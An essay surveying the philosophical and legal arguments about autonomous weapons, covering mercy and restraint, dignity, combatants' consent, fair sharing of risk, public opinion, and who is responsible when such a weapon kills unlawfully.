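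In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons on the grounds that the law sets only an upper limit on the harm armies may do. Soldiers usually do less harm than the law allows, out of compassion, for political reasons or for no clear reason at all. If an army programs its weapons to attack every lawful target they find, the harm rises to the legal limit.

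In a hypothetical case, soldiers might encounter 100 lawful targets, kill 70 of them and also kill five civilians by mistake. A machine that killed every lawful target and no civilians would kill 100 people instead of 75, all lawfully. Nobody knows how large the real difference would be, because armies record the shots they fire but rarely the ones they decide not to fire.

Commanders can prevent this by giving the machine stricter rules than the law requires. The ICRC notes that rules of engagement sometimes forbid lethal force against people whom the law would allow soldiers to attack. Canada's armed forces adopted a doctrine on child soldiers in 2017, reportedly the first of its kind. An army could likewise program a weapon never to attack anyone who looks like a child. Such a weapon would have spared the girl if it had recognised her as a child.

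Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that Scharre asked at Stanford how anyone would write such rules down ahead of time. The difficulty lies in situations that nobody thought to list, and the girl is a poor example because everyone knows in advance that there may be children in a war zone. An enemy might also learn the rule and send more children with radios, although whoever sent this girl was probably already counting on the soldiers' reluctance to shoot.

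Restraint can lead to harm whether a rule requires it or a soldier chooses it. Provost recalls that in Sierra Leone, a group made up mostly of armed children captured a squad of British soldiers who had hesitated to open fire. Two weeks later, the British launched a rescue that killed between 25 and 150 of the group.

### Naked soldiers

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of unplanned mercy in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). They became known as the "naked soldier" cases because some of the enemies were bathing. In one, from the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. In another, from the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and did not like the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German.

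These men were lawful targets, and their enemies could not have captured them. The philosopher Daniel Restrepo argues that killing soldiers in this position is usually wrong and that the spirit of the law already protects them. Zając, in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, replies that a helpless soldier is not necessarily harmless. A man in the bath cannot hurt the sniper watching him, but he may be a deadly threat to other people an hour later. Soldiers have to wash, eat and sleep to fight, and their commanders would order them to if necessary. If it were wrong to kill an enemy because he was off guard, most ambushes and air strikes would be wrong too.

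Zając's argument is strong against a general duty to spare people who are off guard. It also gives reason to think that mercy is not always admirable, because the sniper's comrades may be harmed as a result. But Orwell was reacting to one man with his trousers falling down, not following a general rule. A commander who programs a weapon can decide beforehand to spare certain kinds of people, but cannot react to a particular person. Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the possibility of such a reaction, though they concede that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering enough, the benefit might outweigh its loss.

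### Can lawful killing be wrong on a large scale?

Eggert (2022) argues in *Handle With Care* that a weapon could obey the law perfectly and still kill wrongly on a massive scale, because the law gives both sides the same permission to kill. Russian soldiers who invaded Ukraine may lawfully kill Ukrainian soldiers, who have done nothing wrong by defending their country. The law also permits them to kill civilians incidentally if the harm is not excessive relative to Russia's military advantage, although no harm is morally proportionate to an unjust aim.

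Eggert thinks the law is right to be this permissive with people, because soldiers often can't tell whether their cause is just, governments deceive or coerce some of them, and it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their lives. These reasons don't apply to machines, which have no lives to defend and need no excuse, so she wants stricter rules for autonomous weapons, based on each person's right not to be harmed. Until such rules are feasible, states could restrict the weapons to attacking physical property or using non-lethal force.

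The main difficulty with Eggert's argument is that a person still launches the weapon, and that person may have been deceived or coerced. A cruise missile has no life to defend either, yet under the law its crew's permission covers what the missile does. Eggert answers that a law we can justify for human fighters may not be justified for automated killing. She is right, but this doesn't explain why an autonomous weapon needs stricter rules than the missile. Soldiers' consciences don't solve the problem she describes either, since armies with unjust aims usually find enough people willing to fight.

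### Discretion also permits cruelty

Orwell used his freedom to spare a man, but a soldier can also use that freedom to kill, as Graves's sergeant did. Scharre's team agreed about the girl, but not every force would. Provost describes a Sri Lankan air strike on what the government considered a rebel training camp, which reportedly killed 61 minors, most of them girls. The details are disputed, but the government insisted that it could target and kill any child who took up arms.

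Soldiers also use their discretion unevenly. A soldier may spare an enemy who reminds him of his brother and shoot the next one, and the survey of American troops in Iraq linked anger to mistreatment of civilians. A rule against attacking children, programmed into an autonomous weapon, would protect every child its sensors recognised, regardless of the unit's mood. Heller likewise rejects the argument against autonomous weapons that relies on human compassion.

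*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) argues that killing with these weapons is always systematic, and that systematic violence weakens humanitarian restraint. It draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on how routine and dehumanisation make atrocities easier, and warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral abilities through disuse. But its historical examples include genocide and ethnic cleansing, which humans carried out. These examples suggest that conscience is a poor defence against organised killing and protects people better in small encounters like the one on the mountain.

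Sometimes one person's judgement matters a great deal. *Army of None* also tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov thought it odd that a surprise attack would involve so few, and ground radars showed nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. A machine programmed to wait for radar confirmation would also have got this right. But someone would have had to foresee the need for that rule, whereas Petrov worked out for himself that he had reason to doubt the report.

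### Can AI models make such judgements?

Scharre wrote in his 2018 book that AI programs could identify objects but could not connect them into a larger picture. That is no longer true of the best models. Given a written description of an unusual situation, a large language model can weigh considerations that nobody listed for it, such as the fact that a child did not choose to take part. Most current models would probably advise against shooting the girl.

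Her story is a poor test, though, because it has been online for years along with Scharre's view of it. A better test would use unpublished situations, including some in which holding fire would get other people killed. Those cases would help show whether a model can discern when mercy is appropriate or just recommends it every time.

A model on a drone would also have to understand what its sensors were picking up. On the mountain, the Rangers' moral judgement was easy, but they misidentified the sound of the radio. The model would need to be consistent too, and many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were not.

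Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would lose force if weapons could refrain from attacks that the law allows. In 2025 they saw few signs of concrete plans to build such weapons, and worried that a machine that imitated people might also imitate their fear and hatred. Language models learn from human writing, some of it cruel, but developers then train them to behave better than much of that writing would lead them to. The worry is therefore more serious for a system that only copies what soldiers do.

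### Does it matter that a person decides?

If all that matters is whether the girl lives, a machine that reliably spares her is as good as a Ranger who does. Someone who still wants a person to decide needs another reason, and a common one is the dignity of the person killed.

Another possible reason is that mercy is valuable in itself. The Rangers let the girl go although it put them in danger, and a machine would seem to give up nothing by doing the same. That is a reason to admire the Rangers, but it would be strange to expose a child to a greater risk of death so that a soldier has the chance to be merciful.

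A more practical reason is that the army does not control soldiers' consciences. A government that wants fewer people spared has to persuade or threaten thousands of soldiers, and some will still aim to miss. If it controls a model, it can retrain it to spare fewer people, or to follow unlawful orders. Good test results could show how readily the model spared people when it was tested, but its owner could still change it afterwards.

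## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone?

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to an autonomous weapon even if it obeyed the laws of war, made fewer mistakes than soldiers and spared everyone a decent soldier would spare, and even if its owner never tampered with it. According to Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, such an objection has to count against the weapon even if it would win a just war with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops.

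### The argument from dignity

The best-known objection of this kind comes from the lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro. In outline, it runs:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless a human being has weighed the decision to kill that person.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, no human being has weighed that decision.
3. Killing people with autonomous weapons is therefore wrong, even if they are lawful targets.

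Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, calls for a treaty that requires an informed and considered human decision whenever force is used to take a life. An operator who approves a stream of targets without enough time, training or information would not meet this requirement. Asaro separates the question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from the question of whether it ought to make them.

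In a 2016 passage that Heller quotes, Heyns argued that how a decision to kill is weighed matters even to someone who will die either way, because a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

Some legal systems put dignity before saving lives. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* gives the example of a German law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. German judges struck down the law in 2006, partly because it treated the passengers as objects. The comparison with war is imperfect because those passengers were innocent, whereas soldiers may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier without knowing anything else about him.

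The main difficulty with requiring a human to weigh each death is that most killing in modern war would then be wrong. Heller points to bombers at 25,000 feet, artillery crews who fire back at guns located by radar, and drone strikes on unidentified men. He also quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing ants. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Heller says that even in close combat, most soldiers are just trying to survive.

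Asaro replies that people can reduce human decisions to the level of a machine's, but that this is no reason to lower the standard by which we judge those decisions. This is a fair point, since a moral rule can be sound even if most people break it. But anyone who makes this reply must also object to high-altitude bombing and artillery barrages, and few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery. Leveringhaus concludes that either all of these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them do.

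Another version of the argument concerns what victims experience. Heller answers that someone about to be hit by a missile cannot tell whether a person or a machine selected the target. Horowitz asks why an instant death from a machine's bullet should be worse than being bludgeoned or burned by a person. These are good answers to a claim about feelings, but someone can be wronged without feeling it. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if the defendant is guilty and never learns about the coin.

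Asaro makes a related comparison with courts, where due process includes the right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. The comparison fits policing better than war, because soldiers don't give the enemy a hearing before shooting. Heyns's strongest wording was also about policing. The ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* quotes him calling the use of unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

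### The argument from reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered an argument about the killer instead of the victim:

1. There is a serious moral objection to leaving the choice of whom to kill to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which machines lack.
3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting machines choose whom to kill, even if they choose correctly.

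They support it with two imaginary soldiers. The first is a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill members of the ethnic group his country is fighting. He attacks only lawful targets, yet many people would feel that something is wrong with what he does. The second is a sociopath who follows every rule but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most of us would be troubled by a government that deliberately filled its army with such men, and an army of machines would be similar.

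Skerker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that if a machine cannot act for the right reasons, it cannot act for the wrong ones either. The racist repels us because of his hatred, which a machine lacks. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. The sociopath is a closer comparison, because he lacks concern for his victims but does not hate them. But he may make us uneasy because we suspect that he will break the rules one day. If we stipulate that he never will, it is much less clear that his victims have any special complaint.

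The Defense One essay raises a different objection, that nobody expects moral reflection from a guided missile or a military dog, so expecting it of an autonomous weapon may be a category mistake. The people who design and launch the weapon could do the reflecting instead. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would answer that an autonomous weapon differs from a missile because it does a soldier's job, including choosing between targets.

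The claim that machines cannot act for reasons can also be disputed. Today's language models can explain why a child should be spared and choose accordingly. On this argument, that is not enough to count as acting for a reason, because the model would also have to believe what it writes and want the child to live. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could have such beliefs and desires, and the argument would not apply to a machine that did.

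Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think their objection can be outweighed. They write that it might well be if autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. A supporter of these weapons could therefore accept their whole argument and still use a machine as good as the one imagined at the start.

### The contract between fighters

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later looked for an objection that does not depend on soldiers' motives. They based it on what makes it permissible for soldiers to kill one another.

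1. People ordinarily have a right not to be killed.
2. By joining an army, a soldier gives up part of that right, but only towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Those soldiers give up the same, so each side can attack the other without wronging anyone.
3. A person can give such a permission only to a being that has moral duties of its own, and having duties requires an understanding of what life is worth to the person living it.
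4. A machine has no such understanding, because it neither values its own life nor fears death.
5. Soldiers have therefore not given machines permission to target them, and an officer who sends a machine to do so wrongs the soldiers it kills.

Nobody signs this contract, but Skerker and colleagues treat soldiers as if they had agreed to it, because it allows both sides to defend their countries while protecting both from needless suffering. They also need to explain why an officer with permission to kill cannot pass that permission on. They point out that an accountant may read a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm. Similarly, an army that sent trained dogs or children to kill enemy soldiers would wrong those soldiers.

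On this account a rifle is acceptable because the soldier does the targeting, and so is a long-range missile. The officer who fires it from a submarine may be far from the people it kills, but he decides to target them and can grapple with what he has done.

Skerker and colleagues discuss a dilemma that critics can raise in reply. If an autonomous weapon is simple, it is a tool like the rifle, and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to apply the laws of war, perhaps it also understands enough to be given the permission. They concede the point about simple weapons, but argue that a sophisticated one could outperform soldiers without any moral understanding. Soldiers often break the rules because they mistake a camera for a gun or react too slowly, and a machine could avoid many of these errors.

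That answer is plausible, but it has an odd consequence. A crude weapon that attacks anything warm would not breach the contract, because it is only a tool, while one that carefully spared medics and the wounded might. (The crude weapon would probably be wrong for other reasons.)

The contract also exists because it benefits both armies. If machines killed fewer soldiers and recognised surrender more reliably, soldiers choosing the rules in advance would have good reason to allow them. They could give the permission to the enemy officer and have it cover the use of such machines. Skerker and colleagues reply that an officer who launches a sophisticated weapon does not count as targeting the people it attacks, so nobody receives the permission. This is the step that supporters of the weapons are most likely to reject. The paper also sets aside conscripts, who did not volunteer and make up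 a large part of many armies.

### What if a person has already chosen the targets?

All three arguments assume that the machine decides whom to kill. Heller denies this, because people set the target profile. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) argues that no person decides to use force, because sensor processing determines the specific target, time and place.

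Leveringhaus distinguishes the "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants, which a human makes when programming the weapon, from the "micro-choice" of which combatant to attack. The weapon may attack one soldier and not the two beside him, and it may be impossible to find out why. Leveringhaus thinks leaving the micro-choice to the weapon violates nobody's dignity, because a mortar crew that fires at an enemy position doesn't choose which soldier dies either.

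Heller gives more examples of attacks on targets that nobody has singled out. A Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine within range once a helicopter drops it. In "reconnaissance by fire", troops shoot at a suspected position to find out whether anyone is there. Mines are an even closer match to autonomous weapons, since whoever lays one does not know who will set it off or when. But mines are an awkward precedent for supporters of autonomous weapons, because most states have banned the anti-personnel kind, although mainly for the harm they do to civilians.

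Heller and Stop Killer Robots are each partly right. Someone has decided to kill whoever fits a description, but no one has decided to kill the particular man who dies. How much that matters depends on what the person who launched the weapon knew, as it does with a commander's legal duty to judge strikes in advance. Someone who sends a weapon to hunt for armed men across a province for a week has weighed little more than a description.

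Heyns (2017) argues that fully autonomous weapons violate the right to dignity, but that weapons under meaningful human control do not. If a programmer gives a machine a particular person's face to look for, or an operator sends it where there are no civilians, a human has already distinguished lawful targets from unlawful ones. Heyns adds that the time between launch and attack may matter too.

The three arguments have little more force against an autonomous weapon than against artillery when a person has chosen a narrow target profile, a small area and a short time. That person has weighed the likely deaths, has reasons for the attack and can plausibly be said to be targeting the enemy. The arguments are strongest against a machine that interprets a broad instruction and searches for people by itself. They do not apply directly to weapons that shoot down missiles.

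Horowitz describes a harder case, in which a computer plans a battle but human soldiers select and attack every target. The plan might send hundreds of people to their deaths. If it is wrong to let a machine choose one victim, it is hard to see why letting it plan the battle would be acceptable, yet most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude such a computer.

### Sharing out the risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the crucial question is whether autonomous weapons distribute the risk of death fairly. They accept that a government may not expose some people to extra danger just to save a larger number, so they do not simply count lives. Their example compares four policies for reducing a risk of death in a population of 20 million.

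| Policy | Risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is objectionable, because it gives a million people five times their original risk. G benefits people unequally but makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G if it were possible.

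Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would be like G. The army that owns them would no longer risk its soldiers, and civilians on the other side would be in less danger than they would be from a human army. H is not an option, because sending machines in place of soldiers removes the risk for one group and only reduces it for the other. They argue that such weapons may be used only if the risk to civilians is lower than with an all-human army and as low as technology allows. A weapon could meet both conditions and still be wrong to use, for example because it made governments more willing to go to war.

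These conditions are stricter than they may seem. In the earlier invented example, machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but twice as many in villages. The villagers would be in the same position as the unlucky million under policy F, so the better average would not justify sending machines there. Comparing autonomous weapons with an all-human army is also an easier test than comparing them with remotely piloted drones, which keep soldiers out of danger too. If a remote pilot helped by software would endanger fewer civilians than an autonomous weapon, the second condition seems to rule the weapon out.

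Opponents concerned with dignity will say that fair risk is irrelevant. Simpson and Müller answer that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that people get used to new technology, as they did with self-checkout tills. Hardly anyone now thinks that killing people with artillery is an insult to them. But familiarity doesn't always bring acceptance. States banned the use of poison gas after armies had used it on a huge scale in the First World War, though gas also causes suffering that a machine with a rifle need not cause. *Crimes of dispassion* treats routine as part of the danger because it can erode users' moral restraint.

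### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Widespread revulsion might matter legally even if philosophers never agree about it. Where treaties have no specific rule, the Martens Clause leaves people in war under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and Additional Protocol I repeats it. Some opponents argue that autonomous weapons violate it.

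Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can by itself make a weapon illegal or only prevents states from treating a gap in the treaties as permission. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance.

It is also unclear how to establish what the public conscience dictates. One source is official statements, such as the one in 2019 by António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, who called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus replies that disgust is a poor guide to ethics, and the Defense One essay points out that people were once disgusted by blood transfusions and organ transplants. The essay still counts surveys as useful evidence, though a majority's view is not proof.

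The polling firm Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries in 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants these weapons banned. It found that 61% opposed their use in war and 22% supported it. Of those opposed, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. In a second Ipsos poll two years later, in 28 countries, 62% were opposed and 21% in favour. Both polls predate the widespread use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine, so opinion may have changed.

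Opposition seems to depend on what people hear about the weapons. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reported two experiments that gave groups of Americans different descriptions of the weapons. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Such considerations would not sway someone who thought this kind of killing wrong in all circumstances. But a person could consistently think it wrong in itself and still think that saving soldiers' lives sometimes matters more, much as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do about saving civilians.

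A later experiment came closer to testing the in-principle objection. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed autonomous weapons were more prone to error than weapons operated by people. They found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity made people more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This seems to conflict with the Ipsos finding about a moral line, but the Ipsos respondents chose from a list of concerns and could easily tick a moral reason alongside a practical one. Ipsos also did not ask whether people would still object if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

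## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

People who see nothing wrong in principle with a machine choosing targets may still want someone to answer for its mistakes. "Responsible" can mean legally liable, morally to blame, or burdened by having killed. A court can establish legal liability, which leads to prison for a person or compensation from a state. People can deserve moral blame for what they did whether or not a court hears the case. The burden of having killed is a feeling, and it only loosely matches legal liability or moral blame. A careful driver who kills a child who ran into the road may grieve for life, while a drunk driver who kills one may feel nothing.

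### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should stand trial if an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence bombed a column of soldiers who had laid down their weapons. Nothing malfunctions in his example. The machine understands the situation and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs:

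1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths. An army that kills without this treats its enemies like vermin, and the families never learn who killed their relatives or why.
2. Unless the programmers were negligent, they are not responsible. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
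3. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine whose suffering mattered to us would be a person, and sending it to die in place of soldiers would gain nothing.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes choices that no commander controls but is too young to bear the blame for them. An army could declare the commander responsible for whatever the machine does, but Sparrow thinks this would risk punishing officers for things they could not control.

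Sparrow accepts that some accidents leave no gap in responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar. He would probably see no gap in the case of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, since people apparently chose the petrol station and trained the software on its targets. A weapon directed by a language model would be closer to his example, because it could arrive at reasons for an attack that nobody had given it.

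### Is there really a gap?

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that a weapon without moral understanding is only a sophisticated tool, and that soldiers and commanders already share the blame for wrongful killing. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in raping a 14-year-old girl and murdering her and her family. The Army had waived its rules to enlist Green despite a criminal record. At a mental health screening before the murders, he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet he remained a soldier. His guilt does not excuse the leaders who let him serve. Schieman thinks a commander who relies on a machine that cannot kill discriminately is to blame in much the same way.

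But Green's leaders were negligent, whereas Green committed murder. If a machine had done the killing, the leaders would still be to blame for their negligence, but nobody would be to blame for murder. The leaders had also had plenty of warning, unlike a commander whose weapon had passed every test. Schieman accepts that people who use these weapons will need more foresight and competence, and worries that many people could share the blame.

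Simpson and Müller reject the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, even if that person is nearly competent. Simpson and Müller conclude that those who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are responsible for its unjust killings too. This is convincing if the people deploying the robot could foresee the danger, but less so if it had outperformed soldiers for years and then did something inexplicable.

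Simpson and Müller argue that society already accepts some deaths without a culprit when nobody could reasonably have prevented the failure. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", which specifies the loads and weather it must withstand. If it collapses because a driver ignored the weight limit or the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, somebody is to blame. But perhaps nobody is to blame if the river rises to a level expected once in 300 years, and building for such a flood would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

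The bridge example is a good answer to anyone who thinks every wrongful death must be somebody's fault, but it fits war less well. People who cross a bridge benefit from it, and in a democracy they can vote out the officials who set the safety standard, but villagers living under an enemy's drones can do neither.

Leveringhaus points out that people who launch an autonomous weapon know it may behave unexpectedly and choose, reasonably or recklessly, to impose that risk on others. He also questions the first step of Sparrow's argument. On one view of killing in war, the justification for an attack depends on whether the target is liable to attack, not on whether anyone can answer for it. This view might justify killing enemy soldiers who are still fighting, but it doesn't justify killing the soldiers in Sparrow's example, who had surrendered.

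A senior officer could also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an army's weapons do. This would give the victims' families someone to confront, but the officer would not deserve blame merely for having volunteered to take it.

### A wedding convoy

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack columns of military lorries on a mountain road between 8 p.m. and midnight. The army's lawyers have approved the weapon for this use, and the commander stays within the limits they set. According to intelligence reports, civilians no longer drive there at night. But a wedding party is going home in a line of hired lorries that match the target profile, and the weapon kills 14 guests.

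A court would first have to establish that a person carried out the attack. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) argues that the weapon's user always carries out the attack, even if software identified and selected the target. But the user may lack the mental element, the state of mind that a crime requires. The table shows how responsibility changes with what the commander knew.

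| What did the commander know or want? | Legal term | Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the guests | Direct intent | War crime | War crime |
| Was practically certain that the weapon would hit civilians | Indirect intent | War crime | War crime |
| Had heard that there might be a wedding party on the road, and launched anyway without good reason | Recklessness | War crime | Disputed, probably not a war crime |
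| Had not heard, but would have found out by checking properly | Negligence | Generally not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Could not have known | Accident | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

These distinctions come largely from *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Additional Protocol I covers attacks on civilians carried out "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary takes to include recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars think excludes recklessness. The boundaries between these standards are blurred. Gaeta cites a 2003 judgment in which the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it enough that an attacker "should have been aware" that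 the victims were civilians, which sounds close to negligence.

The International Criminal Court can also prosecute disproportionate attacks, and Gaeta thinks this crime does not require an intent to attack civilians. But it applies only in wars between states. It also concerns attacks on military targets, and the convoy contained none.

**The operator** switched the weapon on because the commander ordered it. Bo and colleagues think it's unrealistic to expect everyone involved to know everything, so an operator may assume that the people who built and tested the weapon did so in good faith. Ignoring the limits in the weapon's manual could be evidence of a guilty mind, but in this case everyone followed them.

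The operator's position would be much worse if, a minute before the strike, video from the weapon showed people in wedding clothes. The laws of war would then require the operator to stop the attack if possible. The law is unsettled on whether failing to abort is a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a court may treat it as evidence of intent.

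**The commander** could be guilty of ordering the attack, depending on their state of mind (see the table). They could also be liable under command responsibility, which covers crimes committed by subordinates. It applies if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so some lawyers see command responsibility as a way to close the gap.

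Command responsibility fits the convoy case badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A weapon has no intent or knowledge, so it cannot commit one. If the operator is innocent as well, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers compare the weapon itself to a subordinate. But states in the CCW talks agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and it is unclear how a commander could punish one. Schieman's appeal to command responsibility therefore works better as a moral argument than as a legal one.

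**The developer** is even harder to convict. Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime and not for any particular war, whereas a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. A prosecutor could try to show that they assisted in a crime, but the Rome Statute requires that they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who deliberately designed a target profile to match wedding parties might meet that condition, but one who failed to foresee that hired lorries would look like army lorries would not. Dozens of people may also have designed the software, labelled its training pictures or adjusted its settings, and it may be impossible to tell whose work caused the strike.

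Gaeta suggests that some of these people could be prosecuted for a serious failure to review new weapons, if the duty to review them applied to individuals as well as states. She presents this as a hypothesis that lawyers still have to explore.

### Why the state may have to pay

**The state** can be liable even if every individual is innocent. Under the general rules of state responsibility, it is liable if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Those rules do not require fault, although a particular obligation may. Gaeta argues that the actions of an army's autonomous weapons are unquestionably attributable to the state, including strikes that the user did not intend.

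It is less certain that the strike on the convoy breached an obligation. Some lawyers think the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers only deliberate attacks, so hitting civilians by mistake would not violate it. According to Bo and colleagues, the United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the laws of war. Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunctions.

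On the American view, the guests' families would have to show that the state did something else wrong, such as skipping a feasible check or reviewing the weapon carelessly. If they succeeded, the state would owe full reparation. But the general rules mainly provide for claims by other states, so families would usually need their own government to act for them. It is unlikely to do so if it launched the weapon.

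In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down a passenger jet, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Since criminal law cannot deal with such cases, she proposed adding a system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and much of modern tort law grew out of industrial accidents. Under her proposal, states would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war involving their autonomous weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime.

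In the convoy case, the survivors could receive money without anyone having to work out what the commander had been thinking. Armies would also have a financial reason to test their weapons well. However, governments would have to accept the system and create somewhere to bring claims, and a rich government might treat the payments as a running cost. The dispute about malfunctions would matter here too, because a state that denied any violation would also deny owing anything.

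States sometimes pay compensation for killings that no superior ordered. Leveringhaus recalls that the United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales shot after leaving his base without permission.

Both lawsuits and prosecutions depend on finding out what happened. In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) want governments to specify what users must be able to foresee and who has to do what at each stage. Investigators of the convoy strike would then know whose job it was to confirm that the road was empty. Boulanin and Bo also want a weapon's behaviour to be traceable to the people who built and used it, and suggest that states could ban targeting algorithms that nobody can explain.

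Such a ban might exclude most modern image recognition. It would be easier to require a weapon to record what its sensors detected, which profile matched and who had set it. These records might not explain why a neural network mistook a bus for a troop carrier, but they would show whether anyone had changed the settings or ignored a warning.

### Blame when everyone was careful

Suppose the investigators conclude that everyone involved in the convoy strike did their job properly. Tests had shown that the weapon attacks civilians by mistake on one mission in 1,000. The commander may have been reasonable to accept that risk for a single mission. But the general staff had planned 5,000 such missions, so it should have expected about five mistakes. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of making none was about 0.7% (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

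The planners could thus be practically certain that the campaign would kill civilians by mistake, though they could not have predicted the strike on this convoy. The families can therefore learn who accepted that risk and why, which is a large part of what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to. Accepting the risk does not make the planners war criminals, and anyone who plans a long bombing campaign is in a similar position. But if they cannot give a good reason for accepting it, they deserve blame, even if the commander does not.

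### The burden of having killed

Scharre raises a concern in *Army of None* that neither courts nor compensation would address. Soldiers bear the moral burden of killing on behalf of the society that sends them to war. If machines did the killing, perhaps nobody would feel that burden, and Scharre thinks someone should. He fears that a society that could fight a war without feeling it would lose some of its humanity, and that there might be more killing.

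Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for lasting distress at having acted against one's conscience or failed to stop someone else from doing wrong. Drone crews are useful to study because they are in no physical danger, yet they may watch people for days before killing them and then see the bodies on their screens. In 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues published a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, of whom 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the usual rate among troops returning from deployment.

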